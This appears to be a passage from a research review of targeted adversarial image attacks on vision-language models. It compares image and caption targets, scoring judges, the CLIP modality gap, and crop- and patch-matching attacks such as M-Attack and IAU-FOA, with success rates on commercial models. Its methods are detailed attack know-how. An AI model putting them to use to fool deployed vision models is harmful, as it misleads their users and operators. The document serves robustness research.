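The choice of keywords can favour one kind of target, as a failed attack in *InstructTA* shows. The target sentence described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man. If the keywords come from the sentence, an answer that matches the picture loses credit for the missing woman. If they come from the picture, or from another model's caption of it, the same answer is fully correct, but a caption-target attack that produced the man and the woman would lose credit for the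 woman.

In studies that begin with sentences, as those above do, the image generator's errors therefore count against image targets. Studies that begin with photographs and derive the reference text from them are biased against caption targets, because that text may mention details that a short target caption leaves out.

Classifiers can introduce a similar problem. To score the pictures that BindDiffusion generated, Dou and colleagues had OpenCLIP choose the best match from ten animal labels, so a picture counted as a tiger if "a tiger" fitted better than the other nine. In the test with a different victim encoder, OpenCLIP also produced the embeddings used to generate those pictures. This may have raised the success rates for both targets, which were 46% for captions and 86% for images at a limit of 8. The word count for PandaGPT's texts avoids this problem and shows a similar gap between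 them.

### Judges draw the line in different places

A language-model judge can recognise that "a puppy" matches "a young dog", which keyword matching would miss. But its verdict depends on its instructions, which differed between papers. *InstructTA* asked the judge whether two texts described the same objects or things. Xie and colleagues also showed the judge the original description and asked for a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

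*SGHA-Attack* cites that second method but must have counted only full successes. One of its other baselines fooled UniDiffuser 72.3% of the time and had a targeted success rate of 18.0%. If every fooled answer had earned half a point, that rate would have been at least 36%.

The scoring method can have a very large effect on published results. For caption targets on MiniGPT-4, *InstructTA* reports a CLIP score of 0.606 and a success rate of 12.1%, while *SGHA-Attack* reports a lower CLIP score of 0.546 but a success rate of 72.0%. The two papers used different questions and target sentences, so the judge may not be the only cause of the gap, but both success rates are hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

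The choice of measure also affects the main disagreement between these two papers. On BLIP-2, the average CLIP scores of the two targets differ by only 0.001 in *InstructTA* and 0.008 in *SGHA-Attack*, so both results look like near ties on that measure alone. The judged success rates differ by 1.3 and 12.2 percentage points, respectively.

The scoring prompt printed in the supplement to *Chain of Attack* contains a mistake. Its rule for a score of 1 compares the generated text with "the actual generated text" instead of with the target. In the sample judgements, the judge makes the intended comparison, but a different model might apply the rule literally.

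### One answer, several verdicts

The same supplement contains captions that an image-to-text model wrote at successive stages of an attack, with their CLIP scores. The attack started from a photograph of chickens, and the target was "A close up of a vase with flowers". At one stage the caption was "A girl with flowers", which scored 0.746.

This is a good result by CLIP score, because it is above 0.700, the average for image targets on UniDiffuser in the same paper. The caption passes a keyword test for "flowers" but fails one for "vase". A judge asked whether the two texts describe the same objects should say no, because the girl is not in the target and the vase is not in the caption. On the three-point scale, a judge could reasonably give 1, because flowers appear in both, or 0.5, because the main object is now a girl.

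An earlier caption in the sequence, "Rooster in the garden", still described the original photograph correctly and scored 0.605 against the vase of flowers. That is higher than the 0.564 average for image targets on MiniGPT-4 in *SGHA-Attack*, where the judge found the target in 81% of the answers.

The success rates also differ in how they count a score of 0.5, which adds half a success under the definition in *Chain of Attack* and nothing in *InstructTA*. In one case, the target was "A person is laying on a bed with a cat", and the victim model's output described a table and chair with a laptop. The judge gave this output 0.5, with a comment that it came nowhere near the target.

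### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison isolates the effect of the target only if both attacks use the same original photographs, surrogate, pixel limit, number of steps and random starting changes. Any extra technique, such as cropping the image at each step or using several surrogates at once, must apply to both. The victims must also be the same versions of the same models, with the same question and text-generation settings.

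The image target and the caption target should express the same content. The simplest way to ensure this is to generate the picture from the caption and have someone who doesn't know the results check that it shows everything the caption mentions. One picture per caption is still a weak test. *SGHA-Attack* points out that a single picture captures only one appearance of the target and that an attack can become sensitive to it. Attacks may also be sensitive to a caption's wording, so a careful experiment would use several pictures and several paraphrases for each target.

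Researchers should fix the reference text for scoring before the attack, and the judge should not know whether an image target or a caption target produced the answer. If the scoring includes a CLIP score, its encoder should not be one of the surrogates. Reports should list full successes separately from answers that are merely wrong, since the two kinds of target can differ in one of these results but not the other.

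The number of images needed also depends on the expected success rates. On LLaVA-1.5, the *InstructTA* rates were 1.8% and 1.0%. An experiment would need about 3,400 images for each target to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, if the two sets were independent. When both attacks start from the same photographs, it helps to report how many succeeded with only the caption target, only the image target, both or neither, because the attacks can have equal totals but succeed on entirely different images.

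Finally, every victim needs two reference points, its answers to the unaltered photographs and its answers to the target pictures themselves.

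## Why a caption embedding is an unusual destination for an image

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. An attack that pulls an image's embedding toward a caption's may therefore move it to a region where no ordinary photograph lies, and a victim model trained on photographs may not recognise the target there. This would explain why caption targets score well on the surrogate but, in most comparisons, transfer poorly. The evidence is indirect, and the explanation faces a serious objection, because CLIP's training does nothing to make comparisons between two images reliable either.

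### How far apart pictures and captions lie

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name and proposed a simple measure of it. They took 5,000 captioned pictures from MS-COCO, averaged the image embeddings, averaged the caption embeddings, and calculated the distance between the two averages. If xᵢ is the embedding of picture i and yᵢ that of its caption, the measure is

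gap = ‖ (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ ‖

For CLIP, the result was 0.82. The value would be near 0 if image and caption embeddings were mixed together, and it cannot exceed 2 because every embedding has length one.

Image embeddings and caption embeddings are also each tightly clustered. Pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's vision transformer, and pairs of captions averaged 0.51 in its text encoder. Vectors spread evenly in all directions would average about 0.

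These numbers also give a rough estimate of the similarity between a picture and an unrelated caption. The squared length of a group's average equals the average similarity within the group, so 0.82² ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2m, where m is the average similarity between a picture and a caption. If all three figures describe the same embeddings, m ≈ 0.15. In the 2023 experiment, unrelated photographs and captions scored 0.142 on CLIP ViT-B/32, and pictures generated from a caption scored 0.313 against that caption. So CLIP places two arbitrary photographs closer together than a picture and its own caption.

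### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues traced the gap first to the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network maps very different inputs to nearly the same direction. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99, and the effect persisted when the inputs were random noise. Each of 25 random sets of weights produced a different narrow cone of embeddings from the same data. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so image and caption embeddings are already separated before training begins.

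Training then fails to bring the image and caption embeddings together. CLIP's loss divides every similarity by a number called the temperature, which ended at 1/100, so small differences in similarity have large effects on the loss. The researchers moved the two sets of embeddings toward each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's temperature, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap narrowed. This rise gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. In a simulation with six image-caption pairs, the rise in loss appeared only when some pairs were mismatched, meaning that an image lay closer to another image's caption than to its own.

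To separate the two causes, they trained CLIP from scratch on MS-COCO with two starting points. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with an ordinary random start, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they first rotated the caption embeddings onto the image embeddings. Training can therefore create a gap where there was almost none, but the starting weights affect its final size.

Later papers disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without the earlier proposed causes and still found a gap after training. It attributes the gap to contrastive training, in which CLIP learns from true and false pairs, and suggests the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and an imbalance of information in the training data.

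In *CLIPPO*, Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022) trained a single encoder on photographs and on captions drawn as images of text. This ruled out two encoders with different starting weights as the cause of the gap between image and caption embeddings. Pictures and captions still formed separate clusters, with a gap only slightly smaller than in an ordinary CLIP-style model. The clusters overlapped only after they added pairs of consecutive sentences to the training data, so that the model also compared text with text. They suggested that this extra training spreads the text embeddings out. When sentence pairs made up a quarter of the data, accuracy at labelling ImageNet pictures by their closest caption fell from 61.4% to 57.4%.

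Measurements by Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, point the same way.

| Model | What its training compares | Gap on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | 0.82 for both |
| SigLIP B/16 | Pictures with captions, one pair at a time | 1.05 |
| SLIP B/16 and L/16 | Pictures with captions, and two versions of the same picture | 0.57 and 0.49 |
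| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained further at temperature 0.01 | Pictures with captions | 0.88 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained further at temperature 1 | Pictures with captions | 0.007 |

The gap is smaller in SLIP, whose training also compares images with images, and it almost vanishes at a high temperature. An attacker who uses an ordinary CLIP as the surrogate faces the full gap, whatever its cause.

### A model with four axes

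CLIP's space has hundreds of dimensions, but a four-dimensional example is enough to show how the gap between image and caption embeddings could point an attack in the wrong direction. The first axis stands for what all pictures and captions share, the second for "dog", the third for "boat", and the fourth for what only captions have.

| Embedding | Shared | Dog | Boat | Text-only | Similarity to the caption "dog" |
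|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Boat photo | 0.707 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Caption "dog" | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

All three vectors have length one. The numbers in the table were chosen to give similarities of 0.31 and 0.14, close to the values that Zhao and colleagues measured.

A vector with no text-only component scores highest if it points along the caption's other components, (0.20, 0.24, 0). Its score is then √(0.20² + 0.24²), or about 0.31, which the dog photo already reaches. No better photograph of a dog could go higher. The caption-target attack of 2023, however, scored 0.57. If t is the text-only component of a vector of length one, its score cannot exceed

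0.312 × √(1 − t²) + 0.95 × t

and this expression reaches 0.57 only if t is at least 0.285. In this model, then, an image that scores 0.57 must have left the region where all the photographs lie.

The caption also pulls the boat photo in a different direction than the dog photo does. Embeddings have a length of one, so only the part of the target perpendicular to the current embedding can move the image. For the caption, that part is (0.10, 0.24, −0.10, 0.95), with about 92% of its squared length on the text-only axis and only 6% on the dog axis. For the dog photo, it is (0.35, 0.71, −0.35, 0), with two-thirds of its squared length on the dog axis and nothing on the text-only axis.

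Suppose each attack moves the boat photo's embedding straight toward its target and stops at the score measured in 2023. The caption-target attack stops at 0.57, at about (0.68, 0.11, 0.59, 0.43). The image still has five times as much "boat" as "dog", and most of its high score comes from the text-only axis. The image-target attack stops at 0.302, at about (0.77, 0.61, 0.16, 0), with far more "dog" than "boat". A victim that ignored the text-only axis would probably describe a boat after the caption-target attack and a dog after the image-target attack. If the victim did respond to that axis, its response couldn't be predicted from its training on photographs.

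This example is only an illustration, and its axes are assumptions. A real encoder's dimensions have no labels, photograph embeddings may have small components in the text direction, and PGD changes pixels, so it cannot move an embedding freely in a straight line. But a single text-only axis is less artificial than it looks. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Mistretta and colleagues, found that as few as two dimensions can be enough to separate image embeddings perfectly from text embeddings.

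### Images that outscore the real thing

If the explanation is right, some images should match captions better than real pictures do, without showing what the captions describe. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for such images in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They looked for a single image that would match the titles and artists of all ten artworks in a set of famous works, including the Mona Lisa and Guernica. At each step, they improved the image's score on whichever title it matched worst.

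The real artworks had image-to-text CLIP scores of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. One image, optimised from random pixels, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with every title. Another, made by changing each pixel value in an existing picture by at most 15, scored 0.45 to 0.49. A better likeness cannot explain these two images' higher scores, just as it cannot explain the high surrogate scores of 2023.

The researchers repeated the search with 25 randomly chosen ImageNet labels. The image optimised from random pixels outscored 99.92% of the real pictures with those labels, and the altered picture outscored 99.76%. Across the other 975 labels, which the search had not used, the two images still outscored 87% and 89% of the real pictures on average.

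The altered picture's embedding also had a similarity of only 0.29 with the original's, although a person could still recognise the picture. Liang and colleagues found a higher average similarity, 0.47, between arbitrary photographs, but they may have used a different version of CLIP. Freiberger and colleagues concluded that the altered picture had left the region of natural images.

They then narrowed the gap to see if the effect would weaken. They moved every image embedding a quarter of the way along the line between the two averages and every text embedding the same distance in the opposite direction, which closes about half the gap. They chose this amount to preserve as much of the model's accuracy as possible.

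| How the search produced the image | Real pictures outscored on the original model | Same image after the shift | New image made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random pixels | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Through an image generator, without CLIP's weights | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| From an existing picture, limit of 15 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

The middle column exaggerates the benefit because those images were fitted to the original embeddings and the attacker had no chance to adapt, so the last column is the fairer test. The reductions of 37 to 59 percentage points support a link with the gap, but a single image could still outscore a large share of real pictures. The experiment left half the gap open, so it doesn't show what would happen if the gap were closed completely.

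As another defence, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise pictures altered in this way, and it was right on 99% of test images. The training and test images came from the same attack, so this result is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect other attacks or smaller changes.

The experiment also differs from a transfer attack. The search from an existing picture gave poor results at pixel limits of 10 or less, and most of the comparisons in the previous two sections used 8. The results may have been poor because matching dozens of captions at once is harder than matching one, since caption-target attacks on single sentences reached 0.57 at a limit of 8. More importantly, the researchers measured CLIP's scores and did not ask a chat model to describe the images. They showed that images outside the region of natural images can get high caption scores, but not that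 a victim model misreads them.

### The objection from picture-to-picture similarity

CLIP's training never compared two pictures, so if untrained comparisons are unreliable, image targets ought to be the worse choice.

The geometry supports this objection. If two dog photographs each have a similarity of 0.31 with the caption "a dog", each lies about 72 degrees from it. The photographs could then be anywhere from 0 to 144 degrees apart with the same loss for that caption. Mistretta and colleagues call the result "intra-modal misalignment", meaning that similarities within one modality may not reflect how alike two pictures or two sentences are.

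They demonstrated the problem on 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats. First they removed every picture that CLIP ViT-B/32 matched to the wrong caption, given "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", so the captions separated the remaining pictures perfectly. Then they used each dog photograph to search for similar pictures. If the collection held R dogs, the top R results should all have been dogs, but on average 26.8% were cats.

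The researchers also tested whether picture search improves when the query is a text embedding instead of a picture embedding. For each query picture, they kept CLIP fixed, found an invented word whose text embedding was as close as possible to the picture's embedding, and searched the collection with that text embedding. Over 15 sets of pictures, average precision, a measure of how high the right pictures rank, rose from 39.2% to 41.2% with ViT-B/32 and from 52.0% to 55.3% with ViT-L/14. The invented word contained no information that the picture lacked, so the researchers attributed the gain to CLIP's training, which compares pictures with text. SLIP, whose training also compares pictures with pictures, gained almost nothing.

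The misalignment therefore made these searches worse, but only by two or three percentage points. Picture-to-picture similarity in CLIP is still useful. Even in the dog and cat test, about 73% of the top results were correct, compared with about half for a random ranking.

### Why image targets transfer anyway

Image search and transfer attacks use similarity differently. A search has to rank thousands of pictures, so it matters whether a similarity of 0.7 with one dog photograph reliably indicates another dog. An attack only has to match the known embedding of one particular picture. If the altered image reached a similarity of 1 with that picture, their embeddings would be identical, and any victim model that uses only this embedding would have to treat the two images alike, regardless of how far away CLIP places other dogs.

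Attacks rarely get that close, but they may not need to. In Dou and colleagues' tests on ImageBind, a similarity of 0.77 with the target picture was usually enough for the output to mention a tiger. An embedding between those of two photographs is probably still in or near the region of images, where training has given the victim model some basis for an answer.

Misalignment also doesn't make caption targets more reliable. CLIP learned to compare captions with real pictures, which typically score about 0.3 with a matching caption. Its training included no examples of what a score of 0.57 should mean. The comparison is well trained in the region of embedding space that photographs occupy, and a strong caption-target attack may move an image's embedding out of that region.

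This argument applies most directly to victim models that use the global embedding. Many chat models use patch tokens instead, and two images with the same global embedding may have different patch tokens.

### Separating the gap from overfitting

Zhao and colleagues suggested a rival explanation, that the attack simply overfits to the surrogate's weights. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) states the usual condition for transfer, that the direction of the attack on the surrogate must also increase the victim's loss.

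In several experiments, image targets kept a wide lead even when the victim contained the surrogate's own encoder, although this explanation predicts that the lead should largely disappear in that case. This happened on PandaGPT, which writes its text from the same ImageBind embedding that the attack by Dou and colleagues optimised, and on LLaVA when *Jailbreak in Pieces* used that model's own encoder. These results favour an explanation based on where the embedding ends up. The near tie in *InstructTA* is harder to explain this way, because that attack also used the victims' own encoders and the modality gap was presumably there too.

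Both explanations can be true. Pixel changes that push an image into the text region of one CLIP model may not do the same in another, so the gap could itself cause overfitting.

Testing the altered image at several points during the attack would be of limited help in detecting overfitting to the surrogate's weights, because results can also rise and fall within a single model. Mistretta and colleagues saw this when they used four invented words per picture instead of one. Search results on car photographs peaked after 17 steps, and by step 1,000 they had fallen to about the level of ordinary picture-to-picture search, even though the similarity being optimised had kept improving. At the peak, the text embeddings related to pictures as captions normally do, but by the end they had drifted into the image region. A victim's answers could similarly get worse because an image had drifted into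 the text region, without any overfitting to the surrogate.

A better test would move the target caption's embedding into the image region without changing its content. The simplest version subtracts the average caption embedding from the average image embedding, adds the difference to the target caption's embedding, and rescales the result to length one. In the four-axis model, with a matching caption for the boat, the caption "dog" moves to about (0.80, 0.54, 0.26, 0). Its text-only component is now zero, and its similarity is 0.95 with the dog photo and 0.75 with the boat photo. If the gap is the main cause of poor transfer, an attack aimed at this target should work much better on the victim than one aimed at the original caption, but if plain overfitting is the cause, moving the target should help little.

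A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a shift corrects only the average difference between the groups, so the new point may still be unlike the embedding of any real picture. Mapping each caption separately has a similar problem. Mistretta and colleagues mapped each caption by searching for artificial image patches whose embedding matched it. When they used the mapped captions to label pictures, ViT-B/32's average accuracy on 11 image datasets fell from 61.9% to 43.1%. An attack aimed at a mapped caption might therefore fail because the mapping had lost part of the caption's meaning.

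The reverse test avoids much of that loss. An attacker could use an invented word to move a target picture's embedding into the text region, then use the result as the target. Pictures mapped this way still gave an average labelling accuracy of 56.4%, so they kept most of their content. If these targets transferred as badly as captions, their position in the text region would be a more likely cause than missing visual information.

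Researchers could also keep the targets the same and change the surrogate. Mistretta and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of ViT-B/32 that differ only in their final projection layers, one with a gap of 0.88 and the other with a gap of 0.007. If the gap matters, caption targets should be at much less of a disadvantage on the second version. But that version is a worse model overall, with an average precision of 27.0% in image search compared with 39.3% for the first, so both kinds of target might transfer less well from it.

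In their main transfer experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared picture embeddings only with ordinary caption embeddings. Freiberger and colleagues shifted the embeddings but measured how CLIP ranked the images, not how another model described them. It is unclear whether anyone has used shifted or mapped captions as targets and then tested the altered images on a chat model.

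## Patch-level detail: what a target picture supplies and a caption cannot

Most chat models take CLIP's patch tokens as input, but the attacks compared so far alter an image to change its global embedding. These attacks affect the victim model only if they also change the patch tokens. An attacker can match the patch tokens of a target picture directly, whereas a caption has no equivalent. Several newer attacks use this extra detail and succeed on closed commercial models. They also use techniques unrelated to the kind of target, so the effect of those techniques needs to be separated from the effect of the patch-level detail.

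### What victims take from the encoder

CLIP's training compares captions only with the class token, which stands for the whole picture and passes through a final projection into the space shared with text. LLaVA and models like it discard this token, and LLaVA's connector converts the patch tokens directly, without that projection. BLIP-2's querying transformer also works from the encoder's output tokens, which it condenses into a smaller set of vectors.

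UniDiffuser appears to be an exception. It takes in CLIP's global image embedding and a compressed version of the picture from a separate encoder. If the surrogate was the same version of CLIP, a caption-target attack changed one of UniDiffuser's inputs directly. That would explain why UniDiffuser was the only victim model on which caption targets worked well in the 2023 experiment. It doesn't explain why image targets later had a clear lead on UniDiffuser in *SGHA-Attack* and *Chain of Attack*. Using the global embedding may make it possible for caption targets to work, but still leave them weaker than image targets.

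### Patch tokens compared with the class token

Mei and colleagues measured how much an attack's effect depends on which encoder output it changes. Their attack, VEAttack, used the victim's own encoder and aimed only to spoil the answers, not to produce a chosen one. They altered MS-COCO pictures to push the class token, the patch tokens or both away from their original values, then scored LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

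| Encoder output attacked | CIDEr score, limit of 2 | CIDEr score, limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| Class token and patch tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 |

Attacking the patch tokens did the most damage, and including the class token weakened the attack. The ranking was the same on a question-answering test and a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't there.

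The researchers also derived that an attack on the class token changes the n patch tokens by at most about 3/√n times as much as it changes the class token, or roughly a fifth as much for n = 256. Even so, the class-token attack cut the caption score by more than three-quarters at a limit of 4, so changes to the global embedding do reach the language model. A targeted attack is harder because it must make the patch tokens resemble those of the target, not just move them away from their original values.

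Two of the study's baselines roughly parallel the comparison of caption and image targets. One pushed the class token away from the text embeddings of the user's instructions, and the other pushed it away from the original picture's embedding. At a limit of 4, the average caption score on three models fell from 104.8 to 36.2 with the text embeddings and to 22.3 with the picture embedding. The picture-based attack did more damage on four of the five datasets. However, instructions are not captions, and the two baselines measured distance differently.

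### What a picture fixes and a caption leaves open

A photograph of a dog on a lawn shows the dog's breed, pose and position in the frame, the texture of its fur and the colour of the grass, none of which the caption "a photo of a dog" specifies. An attacker can match the photograph's patch tokens and get more embeddings by cropping it to the dog's head or to its paws on the grass.

CLIP's text encoder also produces a vector for each token in the caption, but CLIP's training never matched individual words with individual image patches, so no patch token naturally corresponds to the vector for "dog". Paraphrasing the caption gives the attacker more vectors, but each one still summarises a whole sentence and lies on the text side of the modality gap.

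Image targets also work with encoders that have no text branch, such as DINOv2, which was trained only on images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it as a surrogate in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. With two versions of DINOv2 alone, their attack succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-4o, 81% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% on Claude 3.7. With three different pairs of CLIP models, the success rates were 79% to 96% on GPT-4o, 59% to 92% on Gemini and 6% to 70% on Claude.

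An attack could, then, put the target into the answer on two of the three victims without a surrogate trained on text. The very low rate on Claude isn't specific to DINOv2, because one of the CLIP pairs did about as badly. Developers have since replaced all three victims.

### Matching crops

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, first examined why earlier attacks failed on closed models. When the plain image target failed, 45% of Gemini 2.0's answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", compared with 11% of Claude 3.5's and 6% of GPT-4o's. In these cases the alteration affected the answer but didn't form a recognisable object.

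Their attack, M-Attack, compares pieces of the two pictures. At each step, the computer cuts a random piece from the altered image, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the piece to full size. It does the same with the target picture, then changes the pixels to raise the similarity between the two pieces. With m surrogates, the quantity to maximise is

(1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop(x′)), fⱼ(crop(t)) )

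where fⱼ is the image encoder of surrogate j, x′ the altered image and t the target picture. The next step uses different crops, so many overlapping parts of the altered image must each come to resemble the target.

The researchers tested the two kinds of cropping separately. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims. Zhao, Pang and colleagues saw the same pattern with caption targets in 2023 and suggested overfitting as the cause, so image targets evidently have this problem too. Cropping the altered image greatly reduced the problem, and cropping the target picture as well made only a marginal difference.

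This result limits what M-Attack can show about target detail. An attacker can crop the altered image whether the target is a picture or a caption. Only the target crops use the target picture's local detail, and they contributed little.

M-Attack-V2, the later version by Zhao, Li and colleagues, corrects a weakness in M-Attack's cropping. The encoder's grid of squares is fixed, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes what falls into every square. Two crops that share most of their pixels can therefore lead to almost unrelated pixel changes. In M-Attack, the cosine similarity between the changes at successive steps was close to zero. M-Attack-V2 addresses this mainly by averaging over ten crops at each step, and the complete attack raised the similarity to about 0.2. A caption-target attack could use this averaging too.

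### Matching patches

FOA-Attack adds the patch tokens to the objective. Each picture has hundreds of them, many nearly identical, so the attack first sorts them into groups of similar tokens and keeps the average of each group. It then pairs groups in the altered image with groups in the target picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, developed a successor called IAU-FOA, which uses ten groups per picture. For each surrogate, it minimises

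[1 − cos(global embeddings)] + 2 × Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

Here Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between group i of the altered image and group j of the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that pair. A method called optimal transport chooses the weights to pair similar groups while still spreading the weight across all the groups.

Suppose the original is a boat under a blue sky and the target is a dog on a lawn under a blue sky. The two sky groups already match. The groups for the hull and the water have to pair with those for fur and grass, and PGD alters the pixels to bring each pair closer. FOA-Attack requires every group to be matched at its full weight, even if it has no good counterpart. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for poorly matched groups, whose forced pairings might reflect quirks of one surrogate.

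The most direct test of target detail is to remove only the patch term from IAU-FOA. Across six commercial models, each tested on 100 image pairs, this lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 69.2%, with drops of 12 to 26 percentage points on every model. Both versions used the same target images, surrogates and image transformations, so the full version's higher success rate came from matching patch tokens in addition to the global embedding.

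A comparison between complete attacks suggests a smaller benefit. With the same five surrogates and 1,000 pairs per model, FOA-Attack averaged 39.7% on those six models and M-Attack 34.8%, but the two also differ in other ways, including how they weight the surrogates. Finer detail doesn't keep improving average success, which was 82.2% with six groups, 79.3% with eight, 85.5% with ten, and about 83% with twelve or more.

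### Detail that depends on the question

*InstructTA* uses the target picture differently. In a victim such as InstructBLIP, the component between the encoder and the language model also receives the user's question, so the features it passes on depend on that question. *InstructTA* has GPT-4 infer a question that the target sentence could answer, then matches the altered image's features with the target picture's features for that question. It also adds paraphrases of the question so that the attack doesn't depend on one wording.

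A picture suits this method because it contains details that its caption omits. If the user asks what the dog is standing on, the method can extract relevant features from the photograph, but the caption "a photo of a dog" doesn't describe the ground. Plain caption and image targets performed almost equally well in the *InstructTA* experiments, but that comparison doesn't test this advantage because neither baseline used question-dependent features.

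### Results on closed models

In the 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. The plain image target succeeded at most 2% of the time on any of them. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16. The plain image target has done no better on newer models. The next table gives results from Zhao, Li and colleagues on commercial models from 2026, with the same limit and 1,000 pairs of pictures.

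| Victim | Plain image target, CLIP ViT-B/16 | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 4% | 87% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 72% | 78% | 88% |

In a test of only 100 pairs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack succeeded 85% of the time and M-Attack-V2 succeeded 97% of the time. In 2025, Claude models were the hardest of the three families to attack and OpenAI's were the easiest, but that order has since reversed.

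A smaller pixel limit reduces success more on some models than on others. In a separate test at a limit of 8, M-Attack-V2 still reached 98% on Grok 4.7 but only 44% to 51% on the three GPT-6 models. At a limit of 4, it reached at most 20% on those three.

Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five other commercial models in August 2026, with a limit of 16 and 1,000 pairs each. It succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and averaged 67% over all five. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Jia and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the judge gave a similarity of at least 0.5, while the M-Attack studies required 0.3.

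Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, about as often as on GPT-4o, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3. In one example, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in, but its final answer still resembled the target. Li and colleagues suggested that reasoning models share vision components with the ordinary versions and reason only in text. If so, the reasoning starts from tokens that the attack has already changed.

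### How much of the success comes from the target picture

The main difference between M-Attack, which reached 95% on GPT-4o, and the plain image target, which reached about 2%, was the cropping. Both use a target picture, so the kind of target cannot explain the gap. Using several surrogates isn't enough either, since the plain image target in *SGHA-Attack* failed on closed models even with three CLIP encoders, the same number M-Attack used.

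The next table sorts the techniques by whether a caption-target attack could use them too.

| Technique removed | Could a caption target use it? | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack: crops of the altered image | Yes | Most attacks fail |
| M-Attack: crops of the target picture | No | Marginal |
| M-Attack: several surrogates | Yes, if they have text encoders | About 40% lower success |
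| IAU-FOA: patch matching | No | 85.5% to 69.2% |
| IAU-FOA: changes of brightness and colour | Yes | 85.5% to 67.5% |
| IAU-FOA: adjustable weights for surrogates | Yes | 85.5% to 80.0% |
| M-Attack-V2: averaging over crops | Yes | 14 points lower on GPT-6 Luna, 11 on GPT-6 Astra |

Much of the success comes from techniques that can be used with either kind of target. In IAU-FOA, varying the brightness and colour of the altered image during the search helped slightly more than matching patches. This variation discourages changes that work only at one brightness and colour setting, and it would presumably help a caption-target attack for the same reason.

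Patch matching is the strongest evidence that a target picture gives an advantage a caption cannot. But the main comparisons in all three studies used only target pictures, so they cannot show how well a caption target would have done with the same improvements. A researcher could test this by running M-Attack on its three CLIP surrogates with a caption embedding in place of the target crop. If that version also failed on closed models, the kind of target would matter even with improved cropping. If it succeeded, much of the usual advantage of image targets might come from comparing two poorly optimised attacks.

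The smaller effects in the table are uncertain. Zhao, Li and colleagues report a 76% success rate for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in their main comparison but 58% in their test of individual techniques, apparently with the same settings. That 18-point difference is larger than the effect of removing the averaging.

### Choosing the target picture

Zhao, Pang and colleagues reported in 2023 that photographs and generated pictures made about equally good targets, but they tested only the global embedding. A generator's errors may matter more in patch matching, which also pulls the altered image toward any extra object or background the generator added. The 2025 and 2026 studies used photographs as targets, so they don't test this. They counted an attack as successful when the victim model's description of the altered image resembled its description of the target photograph.

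The arrangement of the target picture also seems to matter. In examples from Zhao, Li and colleagues, successful attacks tended to use tidy targets with the main object near the centre. Cropping may be one reason, because any square crop that covers at least half of a square picture must include a central square about 41% as wide as the picture. Every such crop therefore shows at least part of a dog in the middle, but it can miss a dog near the edge, and the attack then matches the background instead.

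SGHA-Attack uses several pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same sentence, so that the attack isn't tied to one appearance of the target. M-Attack-V2 searches MS-COCO for two photographs whose CLIP embeddings are close to the target's and gives the two together less weight than the target. If all three photographs show a dog but have different backgrounds, they consistently reinforce the dog. The search can also return photographs that share the background but not the dog, so an attacker would need to check the results.

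Zhao, Li and colleagues prefer adding related photographs to heavily cropping a single target. A severe crop can remove the main object, while a related photograph normally still shows it. Their argument assumes that a small change to a picture moves its embedding only a limited distance. If so, mildly cropping a related photograph keeps the target closer to its intended meaning than severely cropping the original does, provided the photograph's embedding starts close enough to the original's.

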